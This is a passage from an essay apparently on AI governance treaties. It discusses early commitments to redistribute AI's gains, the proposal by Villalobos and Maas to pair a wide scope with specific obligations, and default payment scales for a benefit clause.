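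Cass-Beggs and colleagues give a reason for settling part of the bargain early. They think governments and companies are more likely to accept and honour a commitment to redistribute AI's gains before anyone has made those gains. This is plausible because a company that does not yet know whether it will win has less to lose by promising to share. But the company may still drop the promise once it succeeds, as OpenAI's abandoned cap suggests.

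Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, recommend combining a wide scope with specific obligations where states already agree. For benefits, the treaty could specify who pays, how much, and the voting rule, while the Board chooses every few years between computing, training, model access and money. The need to adapt is a good reason to leave the form of the benefit open, but not to leave out the obligation to provide it.

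If governments could not agree on a scale in time, they could adopt a default, such as the UN scale and a small minimum budget, until they agreed on something else. The payers would then no longer benefit from delaying. But they might refuse to sign, and if the limits are as urgent as the drafters believe, a treaty with a weak benefit clause could be better than no treaty.
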